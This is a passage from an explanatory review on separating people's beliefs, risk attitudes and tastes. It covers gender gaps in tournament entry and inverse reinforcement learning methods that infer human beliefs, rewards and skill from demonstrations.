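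| Risky option | Gap between men and women | What the change removes | Share of the original gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament | 32.9 points | | |
| Lottery at believed odds | 37.1 points | Competing | −13% |
| Lottery at gender-neutral odds | 21.5 points | Men's greater confidence | 48% |
| Lottery at true odds | 9.3 points | Overconfidence common to both sexes | 37% |

The remaining 9.3 points, or 28% of the original gap, come from men's greater willingness to take risks. The share for competitiveness is negative because the gap was slightly larger without competition, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

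The 37% needs explaining, because it isn't obvious why overconfidence that men and women share should create a gap between them. It can do so because attitudes to risk matter most at middling odds. A contestant of median ability beats each of three rivals about half the time, and so wins about one tournament in eight. At those odds, nearly everyone takes the sure payment. If she believes her chance is 45%, she will enter the tournament if she is risk-neutral, but not if her utility is the square root of the money. Overconfidence moves many people of both sexes into the range where the choice depends on how cautious they are, and the women in the experiment were more cautious than the men.

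This part of the gap cannot be attributed to belief or preference alone, because it would disappear if people knew their odds, and also if men and women were equally cautious. The share attributed to risk attitude therefore depends on the odds used to measure it. It is 28% at true odds, but about 65% (21.5 of 32.9 points) at the gender-neutral odds, where both sexes are still overconfident.

These figures come from van Veldhuizen's 2017 working paper. In his 2022 article, he still concludes that risk attitudes and self-confidence account for the entire gap. In the working paper, he also applied the usual regression method to his data and to seven earlier experiments, and found that it overstates the role of competitiveness by about 50 percentage points.

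The experiment had only 70 men and 70 women, so its estimate of −13% is rough. It clearly rules out the 69% typical of earlier studies, but a contribution of about a quarter would still fit the data.

The other weakness is in the belief measure. As the previous section explained, someone who enjoys betting on himself may overstate his chances under the crossover method. Van Veldhuizen's lottery then offers him those inflated odds, and he accepts it, so his taste for betting on himself shows up in the comparison as overconfidence. If more men than women have this taste, the method will underestimate competitiveness, whereas noise in a regression causes the opposite error.

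### Putting a price on the taste

These experiments are all designed to explain a gap between two groups, so they leave open whether individuals have a taste for competing at all. If equal shares of women and men love competition, and equal shares hate it, the groups won't differ even though everyone has strong feelings about it.

In *Measuring Preferences for Competition*, Lozano and Reuben (2022) measured the taste for competition of each of 224 participants in Maastricht. They made both pay schemes equally risky. Under competitive pay, participants earned a high rate per correct sum if they won and a low rate if they lost. Under individual pay, a lottery decided which of the same two rates they earned. Since the possible payments are identical, a cautious person has no reason to prefer either scheme, and only the odds and the feeling of competing can affect the choice.

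The lottery's chance of paying the high rate rose from row to row. Someone who doesn't care about competing will switch to the lottery when its chance passes their believed chance of winning. The price they put on competing is

value of competing = (p − b) × (high rate − low rate) × number of correct sums

where p is the lottery's chance at the point where they switch and b is their believed chance. A positive value means that they enjoy competing, since they turned down better odds in order to do it. (One sentence in the working paper gives the signs the other way round, but its formula and its account of the switching points agree with this reading.)

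With a high rate of 2 euros, a low rate of nothing and ten correct sums, 20 euros are at stake. Ruth switches at 20% because she thinks she has a 20% chance of winning. Peter thinks he has a 40% chance, which is worth 8 euros, but his distaste for competing takes away 4 euros. He therefore also switches at 20%, where the lottery is worth the same 4 euros. Their choices are identical, so only their stated beliefs show that the value she places on competing is (0.2 − 0.2) × 20 = 0 and his is (0.2 − 0.4) × 20 = −4 euros. The design removes risk attitude completely, but it still depends just as much on the belief measure.

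By this measure, 45% of participants would pay to compete and 30% would pay to avoid it. Most were consistent across five such lists. Men and women did not differ. Participants liked competing more in groups of six than in groups of three.

A regression estimates from the data how much weight confidence should get, and random error in the belief measure makes that weight too small. Lozano and Reuben instead take the weight from theory, since a percentage point of believed chance should exactly offset a percentage point in the lottery. Random errors then average out across all the men or all the women and create no false gender gap. The finding of no gender difference is therefore fairly robust, at least to noise.

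For an individual, though, the errors don't cancel. Someone who believes 40%, reports 45% and is indifferent to competing will seem to dislike it by an amount worth 1 euro. The five lists guard against slips in choosing, but the same stated belief enters the calculation for all five, so one bad report can make a person look consistently averse to competition. The true share of people with no taste for or against competing may therefore be higher than a quarter. The researchers asked for a new belief when the group size changed, but that wouldn't catch someone who always overstates their belief.

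Errors in belief could also explain the effect of group size. The experimenters helped participants convert their expected rank into a chance of winning, which falls steeply as the number of rivals grows. If participants reported the calculated chance but based their choice on a gut estimate that fell more slowly, they would appear to enjoy the larger competition more.

### Gaps that survive better controls

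Other experimenters have tried to remove the role of confidence and still found a gender gap. *Preferences or Confounders?* (Valdez-Gonzalez, Gaviria and Espin, 2025) reports eight preregistered studies with 1,833 people in seven countries. Instead of doing sums, participants took the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, judging what people were feeling from photographs of their eyes, which few people regard as a male speciality. Each participant faced an opponent who had done exactly as well in an earlier round, and the researchers made competing less risky than usual. Women still entered less often than men, by 6 to 7%, and the gap did not vary noticeably between countries.

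People who face an equal opponent have roughly even odds, but they may not believe it. A man may accept that his rival scored the same last time and still expect to do better under pressure. Men in these studies were more overconfident, and overconfident people entered more. Valdez-Gonzalez and colleagues report that overconfidence doesn't explain the gap, but noise in their measure of it would produce such a result, as derived above. Matching opponents should have reduced how much of the gap confidence could explain, so the noise probably matters less here than in the original design.

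Their gap is also close to the 5 points that Gillen and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. The two estimates are compatible, even though one team reports that the gap persists and the other that it goes away. A taste difference large enough to explain most of the gap in Pittsburgh now looks unlikely, but a difference of a few points remains quite possible.

*Competition, confidence and gender* (Lénárd, Horn and Kiss, 2023) examines the gender gap in competing among people who judge themselves correctly. The researchers tested more than 1,000 pupils in 53 Hungarian school classes and sorted them by whether their guessed rank was above, equal to or below their actual rank. Overall, girls were 11 percentage points less likely than boys to compete. The gap was 14 points among pupils who guessed their rank correctly, and there was no gap among the overconfident or the underconfident.

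The researchers see this as a difference in taste, because accurate girls and accurate boys don't differ in overconfidence. But a pupil who correctly guesses that she came second may be almost certain or only slightly inclined to think so. Pupils who guess correctly can therefore still differ in how likely they think they are to win. Also, if girls had a general distaste for competing, the overconfident girls should have held back too. Lénárd and colleagues' results fit better with a taste that depends on how people see themselves, which would make taste and belief hard to measure separately.

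### Beliefs about the task

The gap also varies with the task. Hild and Hilweg-Waldeck (2026), in *Competing Against Stereotypes*, collected 127 papers that had used 30 different tasks, from throwing balls into a bucket to memorising cards. Men competed more than women in most of them, especially in tasks such as forecasting share prices. In some tasks that people associate with women, including recognising emotions, women competed more. (This sits awkwardly with the eight studies by Valdez-Gonzalez and colleagues, who found the usual gap in a task of that kind.)

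People's beliefs about whether men or women do better at a task explained 54% of the variation in the gender gap across tasks, while actual differences in performance explained only 1.7%. A distaste for competing that is the same for every task can't produce this pattern.

Hild and Hilweg-Waldeck then tried to change these beliefs. They presented one task, which needed both arithmetic and memory, as either a "Math task" or a "Memory task". Calling it a maths task reduced the share of participants who thought women would do better from 44% to 31%, and raised the share who thought men would from 31% to 43%. The label had no detectable effect on who competed. In a further experiment, they combined the label with information about what other people believed, which again changed beliefs but not entry.

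This result does not rule out the beliefs as a cause, because the expected effect was small. There was no gender gap in entry among participants who thought women did better, and an 18-point gap among those who thought men did better. If the beliefs caused that whole difference, moving an eighth of participants from one view to the other would change the overall gap by only about 2 points. The beliefs were also about men and women in general, and a woman who hears that women do well at a task may not revise her opinion of her own ability.

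### What a residual can show

*Gender differences in willingness to compete* (Buser, 2025), a survey of the field, concludes that there is strong evidence that competitiveness is a distinct trait and somewhat weaker evidence that men have more of it. Some of the evidence for the trait comes from a questionnaire given to a representative Dutch sample, in which people's ratings of their own competitiveness predicted whether they chose a tournament in an experiment held a year apart. The ratings also predicted education and earnings, and adjusting for personality, risk tolerance and confidence hardly weakened the link.

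That last step relies on another residual, with the same weakness as the one from Pittsburgh. If the survey measured confidence with error, some of the effect of confidence will remain in the link between competitiveness and earnings. Questionnaires can also mix confidence with a taste for competition in their wording. Buser describes a study that compared eight survey statements with people's choices in a tournament. The best match was "Competition brings the best out of me", which is at least partly a belief about one's ability.

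Lozano and Reuben's evidence for the trait doesn't have this problem, because they calculated each person's taste from a choice and a stated belief, without a regression. But it depends on people reporting their beliefs accurately. Combining the methods could address both objections. For example, researchers could measure each belief several times in Lozano and Reuben's design and check whether the same people still appear to pay to compete.

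The tournament experiments show that the residual left after adjusting for confidence doesn't set an upper limit on the taste for competition. Noise in the belief measure leaves some of the effect of confidence in the residual, which makes the taste look too large. If the taste also inflates people's stated confidence, adjusting for confidence removes part of the taste and makes it look too small. Both can happen in the same data, and an observer can't tell from the residual which is stronger.

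An observer can, however, check how much the residual changes with better measures of confidence and caution. When Gillen and colleagues measured both in more ways, the gap fell from 11 points to 5, as one would expect if much of the apparent taste for competition had been unmeasured belief and caution. An estimated taste would be more credible if it did not change when the measures of belief improved. The same check applies to a machine that infers someone's reward function after allowing for an estimate of their beliefs. If that estimate is noisy, the machine will misread some of the person's doubt about their ability as a lack of desire.

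## Learning false beliefs from tasks whose goal is known

Most of the methods so far rely on people to report their own chances, and these reports can be noisy or inflated. When someone's goal is obvious, an observer can instead infer her beliefs from how she pursues it. The observer can then hold those beliefs fixed and infer what she wants in situations where her goal is unclear. Economists and machine-learning researchers both use this two-step strategy.

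### Bets on a coin

In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), the economists Kőszegi and Rabin illustrate the strategy with a person who bets on a fair coin. They assume only that she likes money and, apart from the bet, doesn't care which side comes up.

| Flips she has just seen | She chooses | She turns down |
|---|---|---|
| Three heads | $85 on heads, $120 on tails | $120 on heads, $90 on tails |
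| Three tails | $120 on heads, $85 on tails | $90 on heads, $120 on tails |
| None | $120 on heads, $90 on tails | $85 on heads, $120 on tails |
| None | $90 on heads, $120 on tails | $120 on heads, $85 on tails |

After three heads, she chooses an option that pays $35 less if the coin lands heads and $30 more if it lands tails. Whatever her attitude to risk, this makes sense only if she thinks tails is more likely. After three tails she makes the opposite bet, and when she has seen no flips she takes the larger sums. This is the *gambler's fallacy*, the belief that a run of one side makes the other more likely on the next flip.

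Kőszegi and Rabin then replace the money with fruit. After three heads, she would rather get four apples on heads and four oranges on tails than five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. After three tails, she makes the same choice with heads and tails swapped. If she has seen no flips, she prefers the gambles with five pieces of fruit. An observer who assumed she knows the coin is fair could make little sense of this, because a run of heads or tails seems to make her want less fruit. But if she expects tails after three heads, she is giving up a piece of fruit to get oranges on tails, so she must like oranges more than apples. Her choice reveals this preference, but because the coin is fair, she gets less fruit without making oranges any more likely.

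How much more she must like oranges depends on how likely she thinks tails is. Suppose each extra apple is worth the same to her, and so is each extra orange. An orange must then be worth at least 1.8 apples if she puts the chance of tails at 70%, and at least 3.5 if she puts it at 60%. This is the scaling problem again, so the observer needs to know her exact belief to measure the strength of her preference. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, find exact beliefs with a variant of the crossover method. In their example, the person puts the chance of tails at 55% after six heads.

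Kőszegi and Rabin concede that no choice could refute the alternative explanation that she holds no false belief and simply enjoys betting on tails after a run of heads. They prefer the false belief because it also explains her behaviour elsewhere, whereas a taste for betting would leave her fruit choices impossible to interpret. Their argument is persuasive for coins, where such a taste would be very odd, but less so for ability, because Heath and Tversky found that people like betting on what they feel good at.

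The same strategy can reveal how much self-control people think they have. Kőszegi and Rabin imagine offering someone a small payment for either exercising or watching television. She chooses in advance which activity will earn the payment, and gets the money only if she later does it. If she always chooses exercise and then always watches television, she overestimates her self-control. If she would also commit herself to exercise when given the chance, the observer can conclude that she wants to exercise and fails to. The method is less reliable when she sometimes does exercise, because she may have chosen exercise to give herself an incentive. Kőszegi and Rabin had found no way to measure beliefs in that case.

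### The two steps in numbers

Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study in which Anderson and colleagues estimated what professional tennis players believe about how the direction of their serve affects their chance of winning the game. The researchers assumed that servers want only to win the game, so they attributed the choice of direction to beliefs. They also had to restrict the form those beliefs could take.

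A small invented example shows how the inference works under the noisily rational model, with β at 1 per point. A player steers a boat with two buttons and earns 4 points if it reaches a dock on the next move. She presses the red button 73% of the time and the blue one 27%, so the log odds of red are 1. In the model,

log odds of red = value of arriving × (believed chance with red − believed chance with blue)

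She must therefore think red is 25 percentage points more likely than blue to get her there. In fact it is 50 points more likely, so she underestimates how much her choice matters.

The next target is an island, and the observer doesn't know what reaching it is worth to her. She presses red 62% of the time, which makes the log odds 0.5. An observer who uses her own belief in the formula finds that the island is worth 0.5 / 0.25 = 2 points to her. An observer who assumed she knew the true odds would get 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 point, half of what it is worth to her.

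A second player who knew the true odds but chose more carelessly, with β at 0.5, would press the buttons in exactly the same proportions as the first. The observer would still be right about the island, because both tasks contain the same product of belief and β. But telling the first player the true odds would make that player press red more often, while telling the second would change nothing.

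### Recovering beliefs from a sequence of actions

Researchers first applied this idea to sequences of actions in restricted settings. In 2013, Golub and colleagues estimated internal dynamics for controlling brain-machine interfaces, using a method that required linear dynamics and quadratic rewards. Rafferty and colleagues inferred students' misconceptions in educational games by choosing from a fixed set of candidates. In 2018, Reddy and colleagues proposed an algorithm that does not restrict the form of the dynamics or the reward.

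Their algorithm starts from a person's actions in several training tasks. The observer knows the real dynamics and the reward function R_i of each task i, and wants to find the internal dynamics T, which are the person's beliefs about what each action does. Fitting T to what happened after each action would recover the real dynamics, so the algorithm has to infer the results the person expected, which may never have occurred.

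It links her actions to her beliefs through the value Q_i(s, a) that she places on taking action a in state s. The noisily rational model, with β at 1, gives the probability of each action from these values. The values must also be consistent with her beliefs, which is the *soft Bellman constraint*:

Q_i(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R_i(s, a, s′) + γ × V_i(s′)]

V_i(s) = log Σ exp(Q_i(s, a))

The first line is the first section's formula for the value of an action, with her believed dynamics in place of the real ones. The second line sets the value of a state to a smoothed maximum of the values of the actions available there, hence "soft". The values differ between tasks because the rewards differ, but all tasks share the same T.

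Without the constraint, the observer could choose whatever values fit the actions best and would learn nothing about T. But enforcing it exactly for every state and action is difficult. Reddy and colleagues instead let the two sides differ by a gap, δ_i(s, a), and minimise

cost = −Σ log(probability of each observed action) + (ρ/2) × Σ δ_i(s, a)²

The first term is large when the model makes her actions unlikely. The second, weighted by ρ, is large when the values don't follow from the beliefs. The algorithm adjusts values and beliefs together until the weighted total stops falling. If there are too many states to check, it checks a random sample. Rawat and Rust describe an economic estimator of much the same form, which trades off the fit to people's choices against violations of the Bellman equation.

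### Why one training task is not enough

With a single task, the observer can explain almost any behaviour by supposing that the person expects it to succeed. If she presses "left" when the target is on the right, perhaps she thinks that "left" takes her straight to the target. Reddy and colleagues warn that the algorithm may infer that she believes any action, in any state, leads to the best possible next state. Adding a second task with a different target makes such explanations harder to sustain, because the same belief about "left" has to explain her behaviour in both tasks.

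Rawat and Rust count unknowns to show why behaviour doesn't determine rewards and beliefs together, and a similar count can estimate how many tasks an observer needs to infer beliefs when the goals are known. On a grid of 49 squares with four keys, a person's behaviour in each task supplies three independent probabilities per square, or 147 in all. If the model allows her to believe that each key could lead from any square to any other, her beliefs contain 9,408 unknown numbers. Finding them would take at least 64 tasks, but a grid with one task per target square has only 49. The count is a rough guide, since her actual beliefs may be much simpler than the model allows.

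Reddy and colleagues therefore add an optional restriction, the *action intent prior*. It assumes that when she presses a key, she expects the effect of some action that really exists:

T(s′ | s, a) = Σ T_real(s′ | s, b) × f(b | s, a)

Here b is the action she means to take and f is the probability that she means b when she presses a. In the grid, this leaves 588 unknown numbers, which four tasks could in principle be enough to determine. The restriction works well for modelling someone who has mixed up the controls, but less well for overconfidence, because it cannot represent a person who believes she can do something that no real action achieves.

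### From simulated users to real players

Reddy and colleagues first tested the algorithm on simulated users of a seven-by-seven grid who had mixed up the four direction keys. The recovered beliefs became more accurate with more training tasks. The algorithm did much better when a user's confusion was the same everywhere than when it varied from square to square. In another simulation, the user ignored inertia and kept overshooting the target, and the algorithm correctly inferred that the user believed there was no inertia.

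They then tested the second step, learning the reward, by measuring how much true reward a system would collect if it pursued each inferred reward function. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which had failed with the real dynamics, inferred accurate rewards when it used the beliefs learned from tasks with known goals. A version that estimated rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than the two-step method.

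Twelve people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. The flags could be in nine places, giving nine training tasks. The researchers supplied the reward function, with a large bonus for landing between the flags, a large penalty for crashing or flying out of bounds, and smaller penalties for speed and tilt. They then looked for settings of the game's physics under which the players' actions would have made more sense, and found that the actions fit a slower game better than the real one.

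They used this result to help the players. When a player pressed a key, the system predicted where that key would have taken the craft in the slower game, then chose the action that would bring it closest to that point in the real game. This didn't require knowing where the player wanted to land. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often. They took 84 actions per minute instead of 18, and the craft's average speed fell by 30%. When asked whether the game had carried out their intended actions, players gave an average rating of 2.75 out of 7 without help and 5.25 with it.

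This is good evidence that the help worked, but weaker evidence that the players held the belief the algorithm assigned to them, because slowing the craft down would probably help most beginners whatever they believed. Someone who knows exactly how fast the game runs but reacts slowly might play similarly. Reddy and colleagues note that people may also know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the real one is too hard to compute.

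The study also found one misjudgement that players shared, rather than differences between individuals. The system helped each player using a model trained on earlier players, so it couldn't have distinguished Ruth from Peter. The researchers checked afterwards that each player's own data led to the same model. The system also inferred only where a player wanted the craft to be next, so the evidence that the method recovers a person's reward function comes from simulation.

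The belief models were small too, with at most seven parameters in tasks with continuous states. In Lunar Lander, game speed mattered far more than the other six parameters. A realistic model of what someone thinks she can do across many skills and situations would need far more than seven. Reddy and colleagues say that larger models would need better ways to rule out implausible beliefs.

### Estimating wants and beliefs together

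The joint method that did badly in the grid was a variant of one from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016). They designed the original for a different problem, learning from few demonstrations when the real dynamics are unknown. An expert's choices give information even about places she never goes. For example, if she walks around a forest instead of taking the short cut through it, the forest is probably hard to cross.

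Their formulation has separate terms for the reward, the demonstrator's beliefs and the real dynamics. It looks for the combination that makes the data most likely:

log likelihood = Σ log(probability of each action, given reward and beliefs) + Σ log(probability of each result, given real dynamics)

In their experiments, though, they assumed the demonstrator's beliefs were correct. The simulated traveller moved in the intended direction 80% of the time on open ground and 30% of the time in forest, and knew this. Under that assumption, joint estimation recovered both the terrain and the traveller's policy more accurately than two methods that estimated the terrain only from observed movements. It also predicted behaviour better on a new map.

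Without the assumption, the second sum provides no information about her beliefs, because what happens after an action depends only on the real dynamics. Her actions then have to determine both the reward and her beliefs. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends joint estimation to larger problems. In its method, each training step raises the reward for what the expert did and also shifts her estimated beliefs so that her actions seem to lead to better outcomes. The paper explains that without some constraint on both, nobody can tell a truly high reward from falsely optimistic dynamics.

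Reddy and colleagues found the same difficulty with their algorithm. It can in principle learn from tasks with unknown rewards, but they report that this usually makes the person's actual beliefs too hard to find, so the algorithm relies mostly on the known goals in its training tasks.

### Learning how the person plans

People can plan badly for reasons other than a false belief about dynamics. Shah and colleagues tried to learn a demonstrator's whole method of planning, including any faults. They trained a neural network, which takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy, to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour on 7,000 small grid maps with known rewards. Then they froze the network and, on 1,000 further maps, adjusted the reward until the network's output matched the demonstrator's behaviour.

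This works only if the demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks. A second version of the method doesn't need known rewards. It first trains the network to copy a simulated optimal planner, then adjusts the planner and rewards together. Without this first step, planning with the inferred rewards achieved only 2.6% of the maximum reward on average, much as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

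Shah and colleagues tested both versions on 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator. Some were short-sighted or gave in to temptation. Overconfident demonstrators overestimated the probability of a move's most likely result, so they took risky routes, while underconfident ones underestimated it. The table shows how much of the maximum reward a system earned by pursuing the inferred reward. All four columns use the same kind of network.

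| Demonstrator | Assumed optimal | Assumed noisily rational | Planner learned from known goals | Planner learned from a near-optimal start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 87.5% | 70.7% | 82.1% | 86.7% |
| Underconfident | 88.0% | 74.7% | 86.7% | 88.5% |
| Overconfident, noisy | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% | 86.3% |
| Underconfident, noisy | 86.7% | 91.3% | 91.2% | 92.4% |
| Average of all 12 | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% |

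On average, learning from known goals did best. But for the four demonstrators who misjudged their chances, it never beat the better of the two fixed assumptions. Most of its advantage came from noisy demonstrators who were prone to temptation. The scoring may partly explain this, because a system can earn most of the reward once it has found the best square, even if it misjudges how much the demonstrator wanted the others.

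The neural network itself introduced errors. The system earned 98.1% with an optimal demonstrator when an exact planning calculation replaced the network, compared with 86.9% for the learned planner. The exact calculation also earned 97.5% with the noise-free overconfident demonstrator, even though it wrongly assumed that the demonstrator judged the odds correctly. It earned only 8.7% with the noisy overconfident demonstrator. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, systems would need to combine learning from data with existing knowledge of human biases.

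### Predicting the reward directly

Later work by Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), *Supervised Reward Inference*, avoids the approximate planner by training a network to predict reward directly from behaviour. Each training task comes with examples of behaviour and a set of states labelled with their true rewards. One part of the network condenses the behaviour into a summary of the task, and another uses the summary to predict the reward of any given state. Training reduces the squared error of these predictions. The network does not have to represent what the demonstrator believes.

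On the grid problems from Shah and colleagues, this method earned close to the maximum and matched or beat the planner learned from known goals with every kind of demonstrator. It also worked for a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and carry it to a target. The demonstrations were only gestures, in which the arm reached towards the target without picking anything up. A robot trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82 on a scale where 1 means the object is at the target, compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true reward. Three standard imitation methods scored zero or slightly below.

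Systematic errors interfered less with inferring the goal than random errors did. In a simpler reaching task, the method could infer the goal even from an arm that always reached towards the goal's mirror image, because each goal still produced a distinctive movement. It could not infer the goal from random movements. A consistent false belief about ability therefore does not by itself prevent us from inferring what someone wants. Inference becomes harder when two people with different wants behave identically.

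Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a suitable network, the method's predictions approach the average reward of everyone in the training population who would behave in the observed way. Suppose that population contains equal numbers of people like Ruth and people like Peter, and the network is told only that they refused a tournament. Ruth's distaste for competing is zero and Peter's is worth 4 euros, so the network will predict 2 euros, which is the best single guess but wrong for everyone. To do better, it would need data on other behaviour in which the two differ.

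The proof also requires that the network be used on behaviour from the same distribution as its training data. If a campaign made people more confident about their arithmetic, people like Peter would make up a larger share of those who still refused the tournament, but the network would keep predicting 2 euros. A model that represents beliefs explicitly could at least take the change into account.

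The method also needs a lot of labelled training data. In the main experiments, Schwarzer and colleagues used 1,280 tasks, each with up to 100 demonstrations and 10,000 labelled states. In the pick-up task with their hardest demonstrations, cutting the number of tasks to 80 reduced the score from 0.78 to 0.50. When the labels didn't cover enough of the states a robot might explore, the robot sometimes exploited errors in the inferred reward. All the demonstrators were simulated and the simulator supplied the labels, whereas for people like Ruth and Peter, somebody would first have to find out what each of them wanted.

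### Do beliefs carry over to other tasks?

All of these methods assume that what an observer learns about a person from tasks whose goal is known also holds in tasks whose goal is unknown. The assumption is safest when little besides the goal changes between tasks. Kőszegi and Rabin's gambler bets on the same coin for money and for fruit, and the Lunar Lander players used the same controls at every landing site. Shah and colleagues call their version of the assumption strong. They think it is reasonable for variations of one task, but expect people's biases to differ across different tasks.

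People who overestimate themselves on one task often don't on another, which is a good reason for this caution. Suppose Ruth's bets on an easy quiz show that she puts her chance of beating three others at 50% when it is really 40%. Her true chance of winning the addition tournament is also 40%, so an observer who treats her as overconfident by 10 points in general will assume that she sees a 50% chance there too. Her refusal to enter then seems to show a distaste for competing worth more than 5 euros. If the observer had assumed that she knew her true chance, the figure would have been 3 euros. In fact she thinks her chance is 20% and has no distaste for competing, so the correction made the estimate worse.

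Carrying over the rule by which someone forms beliefs might work better. Kőszegi and Rabin's observer concludes that the gambler expects whichever side hasn't come up lately, a rule that predicts opposite beliefs after heads and after tails. Moore and Healy's model could supply a similar rule for beliefs about ability, because it predicts how a person's estimates of her own and other people's scores change with the difficulty of a test. An observer could use tasks whose goal is known to estimate what the person expected beforehand and how much she relies on her impressions, then predict her belief about a harder task.

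The observer has to know what caused a mistake to choose the right rule. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a woman who plans to give birth without anaesthetic and then asks for it during labour. She may have underestimated the pain, or she may still endorse her plan but lack the self-control to follow it. A helper should respect her later choice if she underestimated the pain, and her earlier one if she lacked self-control. Underestimating the pain also predicts mistakes about other kinds of pain, while a lack of self-control predicts mistakes about other temptations.

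The observer may also be wrong about the goal of the training task. Suppose an observer assumes that people enter tournaments only for the money. Peter would swap his entry in a tournament with a 20-euro prize for a sure 4 euros, so the observer concludes that Peter puts his chance of winning at 20%. In fact Peter puts it at 40% but dislikes competing. Later he takes a test on his own to win a concert ticket that is worth 10 euros to him. He again thinks he has a 40% chance, so he would swap this chance for 4 euros too. The observer divides 4 by 20% and concludes that the ticket is worth 20 euros to Peter. Because the observer mistook Peter's dislike of competing for low confidence, he overestimates how much Peter wants the ticket.

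Beliefs may also change between the tasks. People learn from practice, although the Lunar Lander players mostly disagreed that they had improved while playing without help. If people are more optimistic about outcomes they care about, as in one of the formulas from Chan and colleagues, a belief measured with a small prize will differ from the belief they hold when the prize is large.

An observer with several known tasks can test some of this before relying on it, by estimating the person's beliefs from all but one of the tasks and checking whether those beliefs predict the person's behaviour in the remaining one. The test is most informative if the left-out task differs from the others about as much as the task with the unknown goal does. It won't detect a taste like Peter's if the taste affects his choices in every known task, because the observer's mistaken explanation would then predict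 those choices as well as the true one.

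## Estimating how skilled each demonstrator is

When no task has a known goal, an observer can try something simpler than recovering a person's beliefs. They can treat whatever keeps her from getting what she wants as a lack of skill, describe that skill with a number, and estimate the number together with her goal. This is useful in robotics, where researchers often collect demonstrations from crowds of people who are unlikely to be equally skilled. The Roboturk dataset, for example, came from 54 people.

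### One number for skill

The simplest skill parameter is β in the noisily rational model, which sets how consistently a person picks the better action. Suppose a driver takes a scenic route instead of a short one 88% of the time. With two options, the model gives

log odds of the scenic route = β × (value of scenic route − value of short route)

The log odds are 2, and many pairs of numbers have that product.

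| β | Difference in value | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | She slightly prefers the scenic route and chooses carefully |
| 1 | 2 | She prefers it more and chooses less carefully |
| 0.25 | 8 | She loves it and chooses very carelessly |

A third route would show the observer whether she prefers the scenic route to the short one two or three times as strongly as she prefers the third route to the short one, but it would not fix the overall scale. Researchers therefore usually set the scale by convention, for example by making the weights in the reward function add up to 1. The data then determine β, but β also reflects how strongly she cares. If two drivers are equally careful and one cares twice as much about everything, that driver gets twice the β and looks more skilled.

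β also differs from actual ability, and how much of a demonstrator's ability it captures depends on where the modeller draws the line between her choices and their results. If the modelled action is attempting a hard puzzle, her chance of failing is part of the dynamics, and the attempt may have been her best option even if she fails. If the modelled actions are joystick movements and her thumb slips, the slip lowers β.

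### Inferring skill and goal together

Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, define expertise as the ability to choose the actions that best serve one's own objective. In their method, a robot watches a person steer it by remote control and considers many combinations of preference weights and skill levels. After each trip it applies Bayes' rule:

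new probability of (weights, β) ∝ old probability × probability of the trip given (weights, β)

In simulation, five trips were usually enough to tell whether a person's skill was low, medium or high, while the preferences took about fifteen.

The researchers also applied the method to six real people. Each had drawn preferred roads and restricted areas on a warehouse floor plan, then driven a simulated robot across it once. Two of them took the longest trips and most often drove the wrong way along the roads they had drawn, and the method rated both as unskilled.

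A third driver was harder to interpret. This person needed 132 steps and broke the road directions 15 times, almost exactly like a driver whom the method rated as much more skilled. The third driver could plausibly have been skilled and indifferent to the roads, or unskilled and indifferent to the restricted areas.

Another driver spent 86 of 148 steps on the roads they had drawn. The method assigned the roads zero weight in this driver's preferences, and the ideal trip it computed from those preferences used none of them. The driver may have stopped caring about the roads once the robot was moving. But people presumably draw roads because they want the robot to use them, so the zero weight may instead reflect clumsy driving. Nobody recorded what the drivers wanted, so the data can't show which explanation is right.

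Carreno-Medrano and colleagues also assume that the person and the robot agree about what each action does. This assumption rules out the person having false beliefs about what they can achieve.

### Skill that varies with the situation

A single number can't describe someone who is good at washing dishes and bad at vacuuming. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, give each person a skill level ρ between 0 and 1 in each state. It depends on how well the person's estimated strengths match what the state calls for. The model, called ILEED, mixes expert behaviour with random behaviour:

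probability of an action = ρ × expert's probability + (1 − ρ) / number of actions

ILEED learns how an expert would act without inferring what anyone wants. Rawat and Rust compare this kind of imitation learning to the branch of econometrics that summarises behaviour without inferring preferences and therefore does not need to assume rationality. ILEED did better than competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, by 7% on average, on tasks that included robot control and chess endgames.

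Just as skill can trade off against goals, it can trade off here against how experts behave. Suppose everyone presses a red button 70% of the time and a blue one 30%. They may all be experts, with experts pressing red 70% of the time. Or experts may press red 90% of the time and everyone may have a skill of 0.5, acting like an expert half the time and choosing at random otherwise, since 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% is also 70%. Beliaev and colleagues prove that their method can rule out the wrong explanation if the observer already knows which skills each state requires and the states overlap enough in those skills. Lowering the estimate of everyone's skill in one state would then change the predictions for other states, and the data from those states would contradict the new predictions.

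Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, keeps the noisily rational model and lets β differ between states:

probability of a trip ∝ exp(−Σ β(s) × cost(s))

One person's behaviour depends only on the product of β and cost, so swapping the two would change nothing. Lerner therefore needs several people who share a goal but are skilled in different states. Even then, multiplying everyone's β in a state by some number and dividing the cost there by the same number leaves their behaviour unchanged. Lerner limits both β and cost to weighted sums of the same features, which leaves much less room for such rescaling. The evidence so far is thin, because Lerner reports only a preliminary test on simulated agents that followed the model exactly. Lerner also planned experiments with data from 88 people playing a cooking game but didn't run them.

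A person's skill can also vary across the features of a task they care about. The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) asks for extra demonstrations that focus on particular features. When it learns from them, it assigns a high β to those features and a low β to the rest, because it told the person what to attend to.

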